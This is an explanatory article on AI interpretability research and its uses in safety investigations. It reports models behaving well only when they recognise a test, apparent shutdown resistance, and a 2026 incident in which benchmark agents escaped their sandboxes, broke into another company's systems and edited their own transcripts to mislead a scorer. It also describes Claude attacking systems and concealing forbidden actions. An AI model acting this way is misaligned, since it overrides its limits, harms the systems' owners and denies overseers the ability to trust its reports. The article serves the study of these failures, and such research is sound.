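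The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation tends to make a model write, has also given investigators useful leads. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens for a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared for a model disposed to write malicious code. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was impressed by the first result because many researchers had taken a while to solve that problem without the lens. But he warns that such narrow training can keep its subject active inside a model all the time, so an accidental flaw may be much harder to see.

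A small test posted online measured how well the lens detected when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, and a very simple baseline, a classifier that used only the frequencies of words in the transcript, scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance.

### When a model recognises a test

Suppose a model passes 100 safety tests. It may behave well in general, or only when it recognises a test. Both explanations predict the same score, so another 100 equally recognisable tests wouldn't show which is correct.

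Someone reading a transcript can tell that the model suspects it is being tested only if the model writes this down. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined it with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. In some cases the descriptions referred to an evaluation when the model's own text did not. The team confirmed these cases with independent methods.

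In one evaluation from the study of the Jacobian lens, a model had an opportunity to commit blackmail. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the activations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously, which it had not done before. If this result is sound, the model's original good behaviour depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, and the score had overstated how safe the model was.

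Nanda raises the simpler possibility that the intervention mainly stops the model from writing that the scenario is a test. A model's later text depends on what it has already written, so a model that never writes "this looks like an evaluation" may act differently, whatever its activations represented at the start. He still expects that part of the effect is real. Without the intervention, the model never committed blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test, so not mentioning a test probably can't account for the change by itself.

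One useful control would be to ban those words from the model's output without touching its activations. If this made the behaviour just as bad, the intervention would have added nothing beyond a simple text filter. Another control would be to remove unrelated concepts of similar strength, since damage of any kind might disrupt a model's good behaviour. The most direct check is to build behavioural tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. The lens could help by showing which details of a scenario reveal that it is a test.

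### When text was enough

Bad behaviour can be as ambiguous as good behaviour. In 2025, some models appeared to resist being shut down, which might have meant they had a goal of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated by reading the models' written reasoning and then rewording the instructions. The reasoning suggested that the models were trying to finish their assigned task. The resistance stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

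This finding didn't require tracing a circuit. The reasoning suggested a hypothesis, and changing the instructions tested it without assuming that the reasoning was truthful. The experiment shows that a tendency towards self-preservation isn't needed to explain what happened, and it identifies a simple way to prevent the behaviour. It doesn't prove that the models had no such tendency, because a clear order might also override a weak one.

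The method depends on the model writing something informative, which newer models do less reliably. A more serious case in July 2026 shows both how much investigators can learn from text and where relying on it becomes risky. AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) examines the reports on the incident. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used.

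The agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found that they had tampered with parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of these changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. The reports contain no analysis of the model's activations, and METR could not run its own experiments on the main model.

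Henry takes this as a reason to develop tools for reading models' internals, since agents can edit a transcript more easily than they can disguise a computation. That is plausible, but OpenAI also said that its usual monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. On OpenAI's account, this simpler method would have been enough to catch the problem, while reading the internals might have helped explain afterwards why the agents acted as they did.

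### Why two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were not in the training data. Ordinary probes did better. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

By the end of the year the team had made a broader change, which Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Instead, it would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those that best suited its skills. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the new approach as built on proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Researchers find out quickly if a method doesn't improve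 performance on the task.

One reason the team gives, which Henry quotes, is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models that act over many steps in complex environments and write long chains of thought. Explaining how a model adds two numbers in a single step is much easier than explaining why an agent broke into another company's systems.

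Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, its main focus had been a long-term attempt to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. It now puts more effort into work that should help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. This includes catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens.

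Lindsey's reasons are mostly about demand. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so the company has to investigate these incidents and explain them to the public. Such investigations often depend on knowing what a model's activations represented when it acted. Lindsey also expects outputs and written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their reasoning internally.

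The two teams announced similar directions, but they judge the field differently. DeepMind's team had found that a favoured technique performed worse than a simple baseline. Anthropic's team expects the simple baselines to get worse, which would make access to the internals more valuable even if the tools stayed the same. Neither team has given up on looking inside models, and Anthropic's still plans basic research, some of it on larger-scale descriptions of how models work.

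### The case for complete explanations

Researchers had been arguing about this choice for some time. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, sceptics of full reverse engineering ask how much of a model's performance an explanation has to account for. The usual measure replaces part or all of a model with the explanation and compares the loss, which is the model's error at predicting text:

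share explained = (baseline loss − loss with explanation) ÷ (baseline loss − loss of full model)

The baseline is a crude predictor, such as one that uses only how common each word is. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7.0, a strong model 2.0 and a weaker model 2.1. An explanation that captured only what the weaker model can do would still score (7.0 − 2.1) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0), or 98%. It would leave out everything that makes the strong model more capable, which probably includes the dangerous abilities. The sceptics roughly estimate that an explanation has to score about 99% to be useful for a large model. The best explanation they discuss, of a single attention head in the small model GPT-2, scored 77%, or 30–40% when the researchers made it more specific.

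The reply is that explanations don't have to cover everything to be useful. The important differences between a strong model and a weaker one may lie in a few places, and researchers could study those. This is convincing if the goal is to learn how a model does a particular thing, but not if the goal is to establish that it contains no deceptive mechanism, because the mechanism could be in the part the explanation leaves out. The defender of interpretability in the dialogue accepts that this second goal would need coverage of something like 99.9%.

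That concession is also the best reason to continue the ambitious programme. Neither behavioural tests nor partial explanations can rule out a rare hidden behaviour, so a method that could do so would be very valuable, even if its chance of success is small. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust against a model that deliberately deceives its testers, but they also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can fill the gap.

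The defender adds that models could have been incomprehensible, but researchers keep finding recognisable parts, such as attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. The sceptics accept that a young field can deserve support before its methods can compete with the alternatives. But they want researchers to make that comparison eventually, and they worry about work that has neither a practical test nor a clear argument for why it will become useful.

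Basic research can also produce practical methods that nobody was looking for. The Jacobian lens study concluded that a model reasons internally with representations of things it might later say. If so, training a model to say something in one situation should change how it reasons in another. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, which they had not trained directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens, and removing them largely undid the improvement. Nanda liked the technique but pointed out that several other theories of how models work could have suggested it too.
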